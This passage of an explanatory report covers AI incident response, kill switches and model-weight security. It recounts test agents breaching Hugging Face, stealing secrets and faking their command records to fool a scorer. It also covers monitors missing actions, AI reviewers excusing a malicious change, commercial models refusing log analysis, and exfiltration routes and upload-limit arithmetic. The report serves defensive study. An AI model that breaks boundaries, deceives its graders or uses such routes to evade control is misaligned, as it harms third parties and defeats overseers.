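| 30 minutes | 82 | 160 |
| 1 hour | 163 | 320 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes (OpenAI's alert to its first stop on 19 July) | 910 | 1,780 |
| 24 hours (California's present deadline for imminent danger) | 3,900 | 7,700 |
| 48 hours (California's proposed deadline) | 7,800 | 15,400 |
| 15 days (the House bill's deadline) | 58,800 | 115,000 |

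The last row is an extrapolation that assumes the attack keeps up the pace of its busiest day for two weeks, which no attack does. The counts include only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and a command that lists files counts the same as one that steals a master key. OpenAI notes that the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. To prevent that, Hugging Face would have had to stop them before about five o'clock on Sunday morning. Stopping them that afternoon would have reduced the number of actions but would not have prevented the worst of the access.

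For OpenAI, 255 hours passed between the first recovered action and the first deliberate stop. Detection took almost 250 of those hours, and investigating and deciding took the other five and a half. Detection would be a day longer if counted from 8 July, when the agents first reached the internet.

A switch that stopped every agent the moment somebody pressed it would not have prevented any of the 17,600 actions, because the last of them took place six days before OpenAI pressed one. Deciding instantly to stop the agents on 19 July would not have helped Hugging Face either, but it would have helped OpenAI. Between the alert and the first stop, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account.

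A second case from that summer took even longer to come to light. An AI agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, the access was not discovered until August, and the government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Detection therefore took between 44 and 74 days, depending on the date in August. Two cases can't establish a typical delay, and people are more likely to write about slow discoveries than quick ones. But in both cases, noticing the problem took far longer than carrying out a shutdown plausibly would.

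### What evidence should be enough

A crossed boundary seems a better trigger for stopping agents than proof that they have harmed an outsider. OpenAI staff saw forbidden internet access in May and saw agents using the server as a route into the network on 27 June, but proof of harm to an outsider wasn't available until 20 July. Stopping agents when they cross a boundary doesn't require anyone to guess what they will do next. It also makes the excuse "this is a hacking test" less persuasive, since hacking tests have boundaries too.

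How sure staff need to be before halting a model also depends on how much harm a needless halt would do. Halting an internal test run by mistake mostly wastes computing time. An automatic trigger that is sensible for such a run could be reckless for a service that hospitals use.

A low threshold can cause many false alarms, but a larger share of alarms are real when more agents misbehave. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Suppose a monitor watches 20,000 agents and flags 90% of those that misbehave and 5% of those that don't. In an ordinary week, with 20 agents misbehaving, it raises 18 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in 57 is real. In a week like the one in July, with 1,200 misbehaving, it raises 1,080 correct alarms and 940 false ones, so more than half are real.

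After fifty false alarms, staff can reasonably get into the habit of waiting to see whether the next one clears up by itself, but that is the wrong response when an alarm is real. Nothing in OpenAI's report shows that this happened on 27 June, when responders investigated and found real misbehaviour. But any company that starts paging people about suspicious agents will have to deal with this problem.

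One remedy is to look for agents that more than one monitor flags. If a second monitor in this illustration has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent, then in the ordinary week about one in four of the agents that both flag is misbehaving. But requiring both flags means missing 19% of misbehaving agents instead of 10%, and waiting for the second signal takes time. At Hugging Face, connecting the signals exposed the intrusion, but the company connected them too late to keep the agents out of its internal systems.

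Responders also need records they can trust. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked part of the record of its own commands. All the cases it found were small tests aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the faked entries were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

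The models revealed more in their chain of thought, the text they write while working through a task. Agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer, and METR found that they seemed uninterested in disguising this reasoning. The chain of thought is useful evidence as long as models keep writing this openly. A company that penalized its models in training when the monitor objected might teach them to stop writing such things down.

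### Leaving the decision to a machine

A program can read thousands of transcripts while a person reads one, so some of the monitoring has to be automated. People disagree about whether the program should only alert a person or also halt the run. A model taking 320 actions an hour will take more than 100 in the 20 minutes a person might need to wake up and log in.

OpenAI has a system that comes close to removing the delay. In its coding product, a second model can review any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent carries it out, and then block it or ask the user. The agents in the July tests ran without this reviewer. When OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These were preliminary experiments on an incident OpenAI had already studied closely, and the report doesn't give a false alarm rate.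 The reviewer also missed some dangerous actions, which matters because a persistent agent will keep trying.

METR's experience is a reason for caution about AI reviewers. Its researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description, and the reviewing model's account didn't make clear that the change was malicious. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR was analysing past events with its own prompts, so a purpose-built monitor may do better. Even so, a model that excuses a malicious change because other agents approved it should not decide alone whether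 to halt other agents.

Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse the attack logs, but the first commercial models it tried refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Responders who plan to rely on a model should check beforehand whether it will handle such requests.

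### Who may stop a run

In its account of 27 June, OpenAI says that on-call staff advised against stopping the run. It doesn't say who could have overruled them, or whether they had the authority to stop it themselves. The company has since changed the rules. Its monitors now read the chain of thought during training and testing of its frontier models, and it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

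The most important change is that OpenAI now expects the teams paged to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, which would not be enough reason under the new rule. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, which matters because all three alerts it describes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend.

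If both 30-minute targets are met, noticing the problem and deciding to pause take at most an hour after the monitor detects the activity. On 19 July, that would have led to a pause at about 13:00, before the agents read the 956 secrets. But responders did not link the alert to ExploitGym until later, and they could not have paused "the relevant activity" before they knew what it was. OpenAI says it is building tools to identify and halt tests by type across the company, which should help.

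The rule also has a loophole, depending on what staff count as a false positive. The scan on 27 June was real, and responders correctly explained it. One responder might have classed it as a true alert and another as a false one because "it was only the evaluation". OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. If staff apply that list literally, the events of 27 June would require escalation on both counts.

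The company is also deciding who has the authority to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Including restarts is wise, given what happened on 7 July. A junior responder should be able to stop a test alone, but only someone who has seen all the earlier alerts should be able to restart one, because a mistaken halt is easier to correct than a mistaken restart.

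OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, and a day would have been plenty of time even at the pace of 19 July. But OpenAI tuned the monitoring after learning what to look for, and an early alert only helps if someone acts on it. OpenAI received an alert about two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

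Hugging Face has also changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That should speed up the response to signals already marked as high priority, but the problem in July was that nobody had marked the signals that way.

### What reporting deadlines would have changed

The House bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident, counted from when the company learns of it, so a company that doesn't notice an incident can't miss the deadline. OpenAI recognised its agents' role on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and announced it publicly on 21 July. A company that reported to the government as quickly would meet every deadline in the table, even though the attack had ended a week earlier.

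The answer changes if the deadline is counted from 27 June, when staff first understood what the agents were doing on the server. A 15-day deadline would then have ended on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would have ended on 29 June, ten days before the first recovered action. A shorter deadline could have helped, but only if the rules had treated the events of 27 June as an incident, and OpenAI could have objected that they happened in a test. In the Medicare case, 15 days would have been long enough only if the discovery came on or after 26 August.

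Reports could also help investigators link what different companies know about the same incident. By 16 July Hugging Face had told law enforcement about an intruder it couldn't identify, and its investigation found the name of OpenAI's internal server. OpenAI had known since 5 July that agents had taken over a server of that kind. An agency with reports from both companies might have matched them before 20 July, though Hugging Face had already shut the agents out by then.

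## Stopping every copy the provider runs

In late July 2026, OpenAI found another version of its research model that still needed to be shut down, six days after it had supposedly stopped every version. In June, Anthropic had cut off all its customers' access to two models within about three and a half hours. One likely reason for the difference is that customers reach a model through a shared entry point, which the provider can close, while researchers can often start a model on any machine they have access to.

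### From a request to an answer

Providers publish little about the systems that serve their models, but large providers' systems share a general design. When the wholesaler's agent needs the model, its control program sends a request with the model's name and a secret key that identifies the wholesaler. A gateway, which is a program that screens requests, checks the key and the customer's spending limit and works out which version of the model the name refers to. A router then picks a data centre and an instance with room for another request.

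An instance of a large model needs several chips. If the model's weights are a trillion numbers of one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes. With 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, an instance needs at least six chips to hold the weights, and perhaps eight to leave memory for the calculations. Each chip does part of the calculation, so if one fails, the instance stops. At eight chips each, the company's six hundred instances would occupy 4,800 chips.

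Staff set the number of instances for each data centre, and a scheduler keeps that many running. When an instance fails, the scheduler finds eight working chips, loads the weights from the data centre's copy and starts a replacement. Loading takes 200 seconds at five gigabytes a second. Many schedulers also add instances automatically when traffic rises.

Besides live requests, customers submit batch jobs, such as summarising ten thousand documents overnight, which wait in a queue until chips are free. The company's own researchers may skip the gateway and start instances directly on research machines.

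Other companies may run the model as well. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it through Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). According to AI Radar's automated summary, *AWS announces Claude Fable 5, the first generally available Mythos-class model* (2026), AWS runs the model on Bedrock, while Anthropic runs it on the Claude Platform. Channy's (2026) launch announcement on AWS's blog listed two Bedrock regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* gives two addresses for requests, one of which can route them within the United States or worldwide.

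Google has a similar arrangement. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of a later model, lists two versions on Google Cloud, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google. Anthropic itself hosts the version on Microsoft Foundry. An order to stop "the model" may therefore have to pass through several companies' control systems. There are also resellers, such as the code-hosting company GitHub, which pass their customers' requests on to a provider.

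### Why a service that survives failures is hard to stop

When a model is spread out like this, customers barely notice when something breaks. If one of the company's three data centres goes down, the router sends its requests to the four hundred instances that remain. If each centre is down 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three are down together only a millionth of the time.

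Faults at real providers follow this pattern. On 16 July 2026, a problem at GitHub's upstream provider disrupted Fable 5 for four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4% and a maximum of 30.85%, so more than two-thirds of requests succeeded even at the worst point.

The same resilience makes it harder to shut the model down one instance at a time. Suppose each of the six hundred instances stops on command 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. In the other 45% of cases, at least one instance would keep running, and if the gateway were still open, the router would keep sending it work.

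The provider therefore has to act on something that all the instances share, or reach every instance and check that it missed none. On 23 June a fault hit Anthropic's chat service, developer console, programming interface and two other products together, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026), which suggests that all five depend on some common part. The models seem to be more separate. After a fault on 5 June, one Claude model recovered in 17 minutes, while full recovery of all five models took more than three hours, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*. If models run on partly separate capacity, a provider can close one and leave the rest running, as Anthropic did a week after the 5 June fault.

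A shared control layer can fail too. If the emergency also disables the system that changes the gateway's settings, staff have to stop the parts one at a time, so they need an up-to-date list of them.

### Six places to act

A provider can intervene at six points between the customer and the electricity supply. The times in the table are rough estimates for a provider whose staff have practised and already have the access they need.

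| Where the provider acts | What stops | How fast | What it misses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User keys | One customer's new requests | Seconds to minutes | Other customers, staff, jobs already in the queue | The customer has a second key, or the gateway relies on an old list of valid keys |
| Gateway | All new requests that pass through it | Minutes | Research runs and partners' gateways | Staff overlook an old address or a second name for the model |
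| Instances | Answers in progress | Seconds each, minutes for hundreds | Instances missing from the list | The scheduler starts replacements |
| Scheduler | Restarts and extra instances | Minutes | Instances that staff started by hand | Another region has its own scheduler with its own settings |
| Stored weights | Future starts from those copies | Minutes to lock, longer to erase | Instances that already hold the weights in memory | A backup or a fine-tuned version survives |
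| Machine power | Everything on those machines | Seconds at the switch, perhaps an hour to get there | Machines in other buildings | The model starts again when power returns |

Staff should set the scheduler's target to zero before they end the instances. Otherwise the scheduler treats two hundred stopped instances as faults and replaces them, in little more than three minutes if it has the chips. Staff can close the gateway first, since that cuts customers off soonest.

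Closing the gateway to new requests doesn't necessarily stop an answer that an instance is already generating, but providers have ways to interrupt one. According to AWS's documentation, safety filters for Fable 5 can block a request before inference begins or cut off an answer partway. A shutdown could use the same kind of control, or staff could end the instance.

Staff also have to freeze or cancel the batch job queue. A job may have passed the key check when the customer submitted it, so revoking the key later might not stop it. And if staff end the instance running it, the job can go back into the queue and start again when the model is back online.

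Research runs are the easiest to overlook. One way to find them is to log reads from the storage system, because an instance has to read the weights from some copy before it can start. The log gives staff a list of machines to check, but it won't show reads from a copy that a researcher made elsewhere. Staff also have to check the reads of every fine-tuned version, since each is a separate file. A stricter company would let researchers start large models only through a scheduler that its security staff control. This would inconvenience researchers, but the company wouldn't have to search for forgotten versions during an emergency.

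Locking the stored weights is worthwhile even though it doesn't stop instances that are already running. If the company encrypts the stored weights, it can withdraw the decryption key, and replacement instances can't load the weights or start until it restores the key. This is much safer than erasing the file in a hurry, and it leaves the evidence intact.

Cutting the power works on machines whose software no longer responds to commands, but it also stops other work on those machines, possibly including the monitoring that staff need to confirm the halt. Data centres have batteries and generators that keep machines running through a power cut, so staff have to disconnect the machines themselves, not just the building's supply.

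The accounts that can stop a model should be kept on a separate system that no agent uses. Otherwise, an agent with administrator rights over the scheduler could increase the number of instances again after a shutdown or start some under another name.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the U.S. government for the first time used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given a small group of customers Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safety filters.

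In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) reconstructed what followed, partly from other outlets' reports. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Officials then held calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the researchers had found a narrow gap and had not defeated the safeguards as a whole. The White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

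The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore closed both models to everyone, including Americans.

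This made the shutdown much broader than the order. A gateway can sort requests only by what the provider knows about the people sending them, so to make finer distinctions in an emergency, the provider has to collect the information beforehand. For nationality, that would mean checking a very large number of users' identity documents, which seems a heavy burden for a case that may never recur. Sorting by account, country or type of request would be more practical.

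The public record of the shutdown consists mostly of status notices. IsDown, which tracks outages, lists Anthropic's notice, and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the one from AWS. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026) preserve two later notices from Notion, which makes workplace software, and Netlify, which hosts websites. Both companies build on other firms' models.

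| Time on 13 June (UTC) | Time since the order | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 00:50 | 3 hours 29 minutes | Anthropic has suspended both models |
| 01:26 | 4 hours 5 minutes | Anthropic has asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 03:04 | 5 hours 43 minutes | Notion has disabled Fable 5 |
| 08:25 | 11 hours 4 minutes | Requests to Fable 5 through Netlify are failing |

IsDown doesn't give a time zone for the AWS notice, but UTC fits best with the others. The cut-offs may have come earlier than the notices. Netlify, for example, was probably slow to report that Anthropic had stopped answering. Nolan's source didn't say when the 90 minutes began. If they began when the order arrived, they ended at 6:51 pm Eastern time, two hours before Anthropic posted its notice.

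Anthropic had to ask AWS to stop the model where AWS ran it. AWS complied, and the other large partners seem to have done the same. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) lists Microsoft's Foundry among the services that lost the model, and access later had to be restored on Google Cloud too. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in every version of its Copilot coding assistant, which it offers through code editors, a website and phone apps. Vercel, whose gateway resells access to models, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know if or when the model would return.

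9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic's notice that existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error and new ones would open on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. IsDown lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 02:03 UTC, 73 minutes after the suspension notice. Traffic from Fable 5 may have overloaded it, though Opus 4.8 also had errors earlier that week. A provider that plans to move users to a substitute model should check that it has enough instances of that model to serve them.

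If a provider and its partners cooperate, they can thus close a model to customers worldwide in about four hours, even one that Anthropic described as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". This is good evidence that the customer-facing part of a kill switch works, but weak evidence about the rest. Anthropic cut users off, but did not say in its statement whether it also stopped internal runs or locked the weights. American staff could have gone on using both models without breaking the order. The shutdown also didn't have to work against a model that was trying to stay on, or on a copy outside the machines of Anthropic and its partners. The evidence that access ended everywhere comes mainly from the companies' own notices.

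### Switching the models back on

The government let the models return in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 back for selected organisations, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Once officials had approved those organisations, Anthropic could restore their access without checking every user's passport. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic must have kept the weights to restore the models so quickly, so the shutdown was reversible.

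The service came back with a new filter. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic trained the filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also caught some legitimate work, and Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 instead.

On AWS, some routes worked before others. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried Bedrock at 06:50 UTC on 1 July. Its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that requests succeeded through the U.S. routing and failed through the worldwide routing, while the second address returned a message that the model didn't exist. Classmethod couldn't find the cause, but one error concerned a data-retention setting, so the customer's configuration may explain some of the failures. AWS now listed the model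 in five regions instead of two, but no longer in Stockholm. GitHub re-enabled Fable 5 in Copilot on 1 July, and Notion closed its incident at 22:08 UTC that day.

These details matter for confirming a shutdown as well as reversing one. A tester who tried only the second address on 1 July would have concluded that Fable 5 was still off. During a shutdown, the same mistake would lead someone to report that a model had stopped while it was still responding at another address. Status pages can also mislead. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, before Anthropic had restored the model.

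Asking a model to identify itself isn't much help in checking which model is running. When Classmethod asked Fable 5 to confirm its model name, it replied that it was Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. That description also fits Opus 4.8. Whoever verifies a shutdown has to test every address and routing option and compare the results with the provider's records of which instances are running.

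### Agents that carry on with another model

When Notion disabled Fable 5, it moved the agents that customers had set up on the model to Opus 4.8. The agents presumably kept their instructions and access to customers' documents. That was reasonable in June, because the government's complaint concerned Fable 5 and its filters, but it would have been dangerous if the agents themselves had been the problem.

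A control program that keeps its own record of the task can quickly switch to another model. If the wholesaler's agent is paying one false invoice a minute and the switch takes ten seconds, shutting down the first model delays the next payment by about ten seconds.

Providers have built some of this switching into their own products. According to Anthropic's support site, when a safety check blocks a request to Fable 5, the request may fall back to an Opus model, and by default Claude re-runs it in the same conversation. The checks cover files and search results as well as what the user typed, so a document can trigger the switch. During the July fault, GitHub advised users to select another model or the "Auto" setting. Switching is convenient for someone writing code, but a provider that halts a model because an agent is misbehaving needs to turn off automatic switching for that agent's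 account.

The provider can go further and block the account from all of its models, but not from a second supplier's. Agents can also pick up each other's work without a control program to pass it on, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July with the keys the Hugging Face attackers had left behind. Stopping only the attackers' model would have left those keys in place.

A clearer error message would help when the customer is honest. In June, developers who called Fable 5 got an error, and Anthropic asked them to update their software to use its other models. A control program can't tell from an ordinary error whether the provider has a technical fault, has withdrawn a model for legal reasons or has halted this agent because it is doing damage. Providers could agree on a separate error for the last case, which would mean that a person must check the agent before it continues with any model. This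 would work only if the control program's owner chose to respect the error. An attacker would ignore it, but the wholesaler would have every reason to comply.

Customers also need to know which models their software can reach. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check internal tools, autonomous agents, alternative model names and fallback settings as well as direct logins. It also told them to check whether a vendor could keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the customer acted to stop it. The firm gave no example of this happening. A vendor that runs its own instances could keep routing requests, but one that only resells access can't once the provider has closed the gateway.

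The firm's advice to record when access stopped and which model took over was meant for compliance with export controls, but it would be just as useful after an accident. If the wholesaler's agent changed models during a run of false payments, investigators would need that record to work out whether the fault lay in the first model or in the instructions both models followed.

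## How copies leave the developer's control

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours because it and its partners ran every copy that customers could reach. A copy can leave the developer's control in three ways: the developer publishes the weights, someone steals or leaks them, or the model copies them out itself. Developers often publish weights, and people have stolen or leaked them several times. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a model copying out its own weights outside a test.

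### The size of a copy

On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face for anyone to download, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. According to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte per parameter, they take up about 1.05 terabytes, which can fit on a pocket-sized portable drive.

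A connection of 10 gigabits a second would transfer the 1,050-gigabyte file in 14 minutes. OpenAI now aims to notify its staff of concerning activity within half an hour, so the transfer could finish before they were notified. If the network limited outgoing data to 100 gigabytes a day, the transfer would take ten and a half days, which would give staff a fair chance to stop it, provided that something drew their attention to the traffic.

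Whoever receives the file needs chips with enough memory to hold it. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes each have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves 78 gigabytes once the file is loaded for everything else, including the text the model is working on. That would be enough for a few users but tight for a busy service. The model uses only about 52 billion of its parameters at a time. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that each step of the calculation uses four of 128 specialised sub-networks, plus one that always runs. This cuts the arithmetic by about 95% but doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next step may use different sub-networks.

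Storing each parameter less precisely shrinks the file. Using four bits per parameter instead of eight should reduce it to 525 gigabytes, but Mistral's four-bit version is about 610, mainly because the format also stores a scaling factor for every small group of parameters. Outsiders have compressed the model much further. Spider's Web mentions a version of about 298 gigabytes, and Lautier lists one of 233 gigabytes in *Mistral Large 4*, labeled "1-bit" although it averages about 1.8 bits per parameter.

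| Version of Mistral Large 4 | Size | Transfer at 10 gigabits a second | Transfer at 100 gigabytes a day | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 1,050 GB | 14 minutes | 10.5 days | Eight 141 GB chips |
| Mistral's four-bit version | 610 GB | 8 minutes | 6.1 days | Four Nvidia B200 chips |
| Outsiders' two-bit version | 298 GB | 4 minutes | 3 days | One Apple computer with 512 GB |
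| Outsiders' "1-bit" version | 233 GB | 3 minutes | 2.3 days | One Apple computer with 512 GB |

Lautier notes that nobody has published measurements of how much the heavier compression reduces quality, so the model in the last two rows may be noticeably worse. It would also be slow. Hugging Face's team ran the model on a single 512-gigabyte Apple computer at about 15 tokens, or word fragments, a second. At that speed, an agent that writes 1,000 tokens before each action acts about once a minute.

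Compression also lets people use older chips. Mistral's previous large model had 675 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 675 gigabytes, which is more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Mistral therefore recommended newer chips for the one-byte version, but said the four-bit version would run on a single machine with H100s or with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. A compressed copy could run on many more machines, including some owned by people who have never bought the latest hardware.

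A developer that limits outgoing traffic has to base the limit on the smallest version of the model worth stealing. For the 298-gigabyte version to take ten and a half days to send, the limit would have to be about 28 gigabytes a day instead of 100. But the thief would first have to compress the weights by running a large job on a machine inside the company, which staff might also notice.

### One copy spread over many homes

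A copy can be split across computers in different places. In *Petals* (2022), Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues describe a system in which volunteers each hold a few layers of a model on a home graphics card and pass the intermediate results to one another over the internet. The system ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token a second.

A rough calculation for Mistral Large 4 gives a similar speed. If each volunteer's card has 20 gigabytes to spare, the four-bit version needs 31 cards, and each token has to pass through all of them in turn. At 50 milliseconds per hop, that takes about one and a half seconds, so an agent's 1,000-token step would take 26 minutes. The two-bit version needs 15 cards and would take about half as long.

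Volunteers also switch off their computers. If each machine is online 95% of the time, all 31 are online together only 20% of the time. If three machines hold each part, the chain is complete more than 99% of the time, but this requires 93 volunteers.

*Parallax* (2025) describes a later system that chooses a chain of machines for each request according to their speed and connections. In tests on volunteers' machines, it had shorter delays and higher total output than earlier decentralised systems. Data still takes time to travel from one home to the next, so shared inference suits work that can wait or that splits into many separate requests, such as sorting a million documents. It would have been a poor way to run the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they took hundreds of actions an hour.

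A kill switch is hard to apply to a model running across a network of volunteers' computers, because the network has no operator who could be ordered to shut it down. A volunteer may not know what the model is doing, since each machine handles only intermediate numbers. So far people have used these networks mostly for open models, which anyone may download, but they would work equally well for a stolen one.

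### Publication

Mistral first offered Large 4 as a preview through its own service on 6 October. For the next 23 days, until it published the weights, it could have withdrawn the model from everyone by shutting off access to that service. It could no longer do so after publication, because the published file is a list of numbers with no code that contacts Mistral before the model runs, and people who download it don't need a key that Mistral could revoke.

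Other people quickly publish their own copies of a released model. Unsloth, which makes software for running and adapting models, offers compressed versions of Mistral Large 4 on its *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* page. That page would stay up if Mistral deleted its own. Hugging Face hosts both pages and could remove them, but it couldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

Mistral keeps some legal control over Large 4. Anyone selling access to the model as a service needs a commercial licence from the company, according to news.at. In an emergency, Mistral could presumably ask its licensees to stop and sue those who refused. Licensees may well account for most of the model's use, since most people would rather pay for access than buy eight expensive chips. But a business can run the model for its own staff without such a licence, and criminals will ignore the requirement.

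The developer also cannot rely on the safeguards it trained into the model. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which it calls the highest rate among the open models it compared. That figure applies to the model as published, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that people can strip the safeguards from open models quickly and cheaply. Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. It gives selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense, a more specialised version, which it can still withdraw as long as it keeps that version off the internet.

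Open models can't be recalled, but that doesn't settle whether developers should publish weights, because publication also has benefits. Hugging Face, for instance, needed an open model to analyse the July attack. A company with its own copy is also safe from the sudden loss of service that Fable 5's users suffered in June, because the developer can't withdraw that copy.

How much this weakens a kill switch for closed models depends on how far behind the open ones are. The British institute put the gap at four to eight months in 2025. The four-month figure comes from a general index of test scores. The eight-month figure, which the institute treats as an upper bound, comes from METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. The institute suspects the figures differ because some developers of open models tune them for popular tests, or because open models do worse on long tasks.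 Eight months is therefore probably more accurate for agents. The gap narrowed until January 2025, and after that the trend depended on the measure, so the gap may well have changed since the institute's estimate.

If open models still lag by four to eight months, one with general ability similar to that of Fable 5, which came out on 9 June 2026, would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027. If officials had kept Fable 5 off the market permanently because of what it could reveal about cyberattacks, they would have gained only those four to eight months. An open model with the same average score might also be better or worse than Fable 5 at the skill that worried them.

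Software companies can still use those months to repair flaws. The institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers getting cheap access to it. Companies can't do much with that time if nobody tells them why the closed model was withdrawn, which is one reason for an authority to publish as much of its reasoning as it safely can.

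### Theft by people

Model weights have leaked from companies that meant to restrict access to them. In October 2022 intruders stole models from NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and the files soon circulated online. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA weights publicly, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks apparently came from people with legitimate access, so better defences against hackers would not have stopped them.

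All three became public because somebody posted the files. A government or a criminal gang that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to do that, so the public record probably misses the most serious kind of theft.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer to get its weights. It also defines five levels of security by the attackers each should keep out. Level one is meant to stop amateurs, level two professional hackers who go after easy targets, and level three criminal syndicates and insiders. Level four is meant to stop the routine operations of the most capable states, and level five their highest-priority operations. RAND thought a developer would probably need help from its own government to defend against these.

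RAND advises developers to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to cut the number of people who can read them. The first measure conflicts with spreading a model over several data centres to keep the service reliable, because each added site makes it more likely that the developer will permanently lose control of the weights. If thieves have a 2% chance each year of getting the weights from any one site, and the sites are independent, their yearly chance of success is 8% with four sites and 33% with twenty.

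*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described more than 100 security measures at Anthropic, including a rule that a second person must authorise access to the weights, and limits on how much data can leave the systems that store them. Anthropic noted that the large size of the weights helps the defender, because a thief has to move much more data than ordinary work requires. The Level 3 standard did not aim to stop states that target the company specifically. According to press reports in July 2025, OpenAI had begun to block all outgoing connections unless staff approved them.

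Agents can get past a default block through its exceptions. In 2026, OpenAI's test agents got out through the server that supplied their software packages.

A limit on upload volume has a similar weakness, since a provider can't set it to zero and still send answers to customers. Suppose one instance produces 5,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each. That makes 1.7 gigabytes a day, so the company could limit each instance to two gigabytes a day. An intruder who controlled the outgoing traffic of a single instance would then need 525 days to remove the full file. But the limits for all six hundred instances add up to 1,200 gigabytes a day, so an intruder who controlled every instance would need only 21 hours. Greenblatt proposed such limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), partly with a model as the thief in mind. Whether the thief is a person or a model,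 the company has to monitor the total outgoing traffic as well as the traffic from each instance.

A person can also bypass the network by carrying a copy out on a drive. To prevent this, the company needs locked rooms, disabled ports and searches at the door, which data centres have used for years. A model cannot get around these measures with software alone, though it might try to persuade a person to help.

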